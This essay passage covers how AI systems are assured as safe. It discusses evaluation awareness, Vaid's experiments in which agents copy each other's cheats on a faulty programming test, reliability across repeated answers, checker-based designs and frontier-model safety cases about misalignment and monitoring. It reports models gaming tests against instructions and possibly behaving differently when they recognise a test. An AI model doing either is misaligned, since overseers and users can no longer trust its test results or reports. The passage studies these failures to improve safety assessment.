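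*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, found a smaller difference. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of runs were unsafe when its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of its other runs. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because obvious hazards could make a model both suspicious and more careful. In one run, a model wrote that the correct response in this simulated test might be to refuse, but then followed the instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

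In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's own measure of such awareness. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, the company's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an assessor can't correct the test results the way reweighting corrects for rain.

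A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it might also behave worse if it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In an earlier evaluation, AISI found that two Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

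Volkswagen created this problem deliberately when it programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Developers of AI models can likewise study logs of real use, but those logs contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that tests are designed to create.

### When agents copy each other

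A failure rate measured on one component applies to a system only if the component faces the same situations there. Vaid (2026) tested this with 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

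When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, teams of agents shared a record of each member's previous code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Under the contract, each agent follows the rules as long as it sees no accepted cheat, and its teammates are supposed to make that assumption true. The earlier circular arguments worked because neither component could be the first to fail. Here, each agent has a 4% chance per round of cheating even when it sees no accepted cheat. If 16 agents act independently, the chance that at least one cheats in a round is 1 − 0.96¹⁶, or 48%. If the tests accept that cheat, about 15 of the 16 would be expected to cheat in the next round, whereas multiplying 4% by 16 gives fewer than one. The union bound allows for any dependence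 between failures, but it requires failure rates that hold inside the system, and the 4% rate doesn't hold once agents can see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

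The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although 84 clean runs are still consistent with a cheating rate of up to 3.5% at 95% confidence. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary work.

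A single sentence in the instructions also mattered. When agents with no other agents to copy were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Engineers would therefore have to include the wording of the prompt, and anything other agents can write into it, in the contract's assumption. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. That would catch this effect, but developers can arrange agents in far more ways than anyone could test.

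### When a high average hides unreliable answers

A component's contract has to state the probability that the component does its job throughout a run, but most benchmarks report the share of single answers that are right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference using 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

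The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Yet Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Success on very hard problems is therefore weak evidence of reliability on easy ones.

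Much of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and 20 in a row right 54% of the time. The success rate over a run also depends on whether the errors cluster, as they did with the camera that low sun blinded for whole drives, so an engineer has to measure it on whole runs.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a model's failure would be surprising, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. For a robotaxi, the kind of error may matter more than the rate. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

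### Letting a model propose and a checker decide

For some tasks, engineers can avoid these problems by checking the result instead of trusting the model. A computer-checked proof is valid whether or not the model treated the task as a test, was exposed to another agent's cheating, or would fail on another attempt.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends this division of labour for vehicles and robots. A general-purpose model can interpret a scene or a request, but it does not control the vehicle directly. It fills in an explicit description of objects, positions and relationships, called a symbolic world model, which ordinary software can check. In the robotaxi, the model could turn "drop me by the entrance" into a position on the map. A program would check that the car can reach that position and legally stop there, and conventional software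 would plan the stop.

This arrangement gives the model's output a precise form, so engineers can write a contract for it. Under the agenda, components would also report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that guesses aren't mistaken for facts. General-purpose models may draft the contracts too, but other tools have to check that each draft is consistent, can be satisfied, and matches the system's requirements and observed behaviour. As with guards that rely on learned perception, the checker can't detect a cyclist the model left out of its description.

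Gopinath proposes a way to check several agents at once. Each component has rules that its state must obey, and it votes on every proposed step. A coordinator allows a joint step only if every component votes for it and the step also meets conditions on the components as a group. Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of £1,000, and each may spend up to £700. If both propose to spend £600, each proposal is within that agent's limit, but the coordinator refuses the joint step because the total of £1,200 exceeds the shared budget.

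Coordinators can have coordinators above them. Gopinath proved, and checked in Lean, that the whole hierarchy meets its top-level specification if every component meets its own specification and votes only for steps that obey its rules, and every coordinator checks correctly. Nobody can prove that a language model would always vote only for such steps, so a conventional program would have to vote on its behalf.

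A system could meet such a specification by refusing every purchase. Gopinath therefore sets two limits:

*L*ₘᵢₙ ⊆ *L*ₛᵧₛₜₑₘ ⊆ *L*ₘₐₓ

Here *L*ₛᵧₛₜₑₘ is the set of behaviours the system can produce, *L*ₘᵢₙ contains those it must be able to produce, and *L*ₘₐₓ contains those it may produce. Checking every step keeps the system within *L*ₘₐₓ, but designers have to show separately that it can carry out each behaviour in *L*ₘᵢₙ, such as buying an approved part.

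The proof is about a mathematical model of the agents. Applying it to real agents requires evidence that the software and its effects on the world match that model. For example, if a bank processes a £600 payment twice, every recorded step may be valid even though the agents have overspent.

### Which outputs a checker can judge

Checking works best when people can state exactly what counts as success:

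| Task | What a checker can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Plan deliveries | Every parcel is due within its time slot and no van is overloaded | Whether the traffic estimates are right |
| Write a sorting program, with a proof | For every input, the output is in order and has the same items | Anything the specification omits, such as speed |
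| Write a program, with tests only | The tested inputs give the expected outputs | All other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Choose where to drop a passenger | The car can reach the place and may stop there | Whether it is the entrance the passenger meant |
| Summarise a medical record | The figures in the summary appear in the record | Whether the summary omits something important |

A partial check can still be useful for the last two tasks, as long as the safety argument includes only claims that the check supports. A passenger at the wrong entrance can walk to the right one, but a doctor who reads a summary that omits an allergy might prescribe a dangerous drug, so the hospital would need other evidence that such omissions are rare.

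A checker that is nearly always right may still be too weak if the model can keep trying. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1 in every 1,000 bad answers. If a model that can't solve the problem submits 1,000 independent answers, there is a 63% chance that the checker accepts at least one. A proof checker without bugs does not have this weakness, because it rejects every invalid step no matter how many times the model tries.

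In Vaid's experiments, the faulty automatic test accepted cheats and so encouraged more of them. The AI reviewer kept nearly all the cheats out of the accepted work, though cheating still spread. If the reviewer continued to approve 1 in 172 cheats, a large group of agents that made 1,000 attempts would get about six past it.

### How safety cases for frontier models divide their main claim

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have to make claims about far more than checkable outputs. Many early safety cases use an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it can't do something harmful. For cyberattacks, the developer lists ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and argues that the model's poor results on those tasks show that it could not help much in practice. The developer must also argue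 that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 method to an argument of this kind in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the case. An inability argument also no longer holds once a new model can do the test tasks, and the developer then has to rely on safeguards instead.

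Another approach Lee and colleagues describe for cases with no agreed right answer is to claim that the AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. They note that the older system often never had a formal safety assessment, so even a sound comparison may not show that the AI system is safe enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a broader argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It divides the argument into eight main claims, and six of them deal with particular sources of risk:

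| Source of risk | Claim about the risk | Claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown severe misalignment in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Risk is low | No separate main claim |

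The other two claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the analysis of threats is sufficient. The claim about threats plays the same role as the side condition in the braking argument, which says that the list of smaller claims is complete.

The rows describe ways the system could fail, so the argument resembles a fault tree more than a chain of component contracts. For example, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and a 40% chance that safeguards would then fail to prevent a catastrophe (both figures are invented). The risk from that row is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. The 40% must apply to a misaligned model, so tests on a well-behaved model are weak evidence for it. This estimate may also go out of date quickly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that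 many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Together, the four claims give less support if they share a weakness. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds, and each piece of evidence is five times as likely if the model has no such misalignment as if it does. The chance of misalignment then falls to 1 in 626 if the four pieces are independent, but only to 1 in 6 if they all rest on the same observation.

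The alignment assessment is particularly vulnerable to test awareness. One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want much stronger evidence than this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The braking proof had the same three parts: a model of the road and brakes, a minimum gap, and a calculation.

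Tests may never reveal behaviour that a very capable system hides, which strengthens the earlier case for proofs. The guarantee can be a probability, so the world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly. Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the proposal speculative.

Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to write, so the verifier is now the least speculative of the three parts. The world model is still the main difficulty. An agent that negotiates by email, for example, would need a model of how people respond to it.

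A cautious world model can allow for a wide range of responses, but then it may be impossible to prove that any useful behaviour is safe. If a model of the road allows a pedestrian at the kerb to step out at any moment, no one can prove that a car passing at normal speed will avoid a collision. To let the car drive past, people have to decide which movements to rule out, then find evidence that pedestrians rarely make them.
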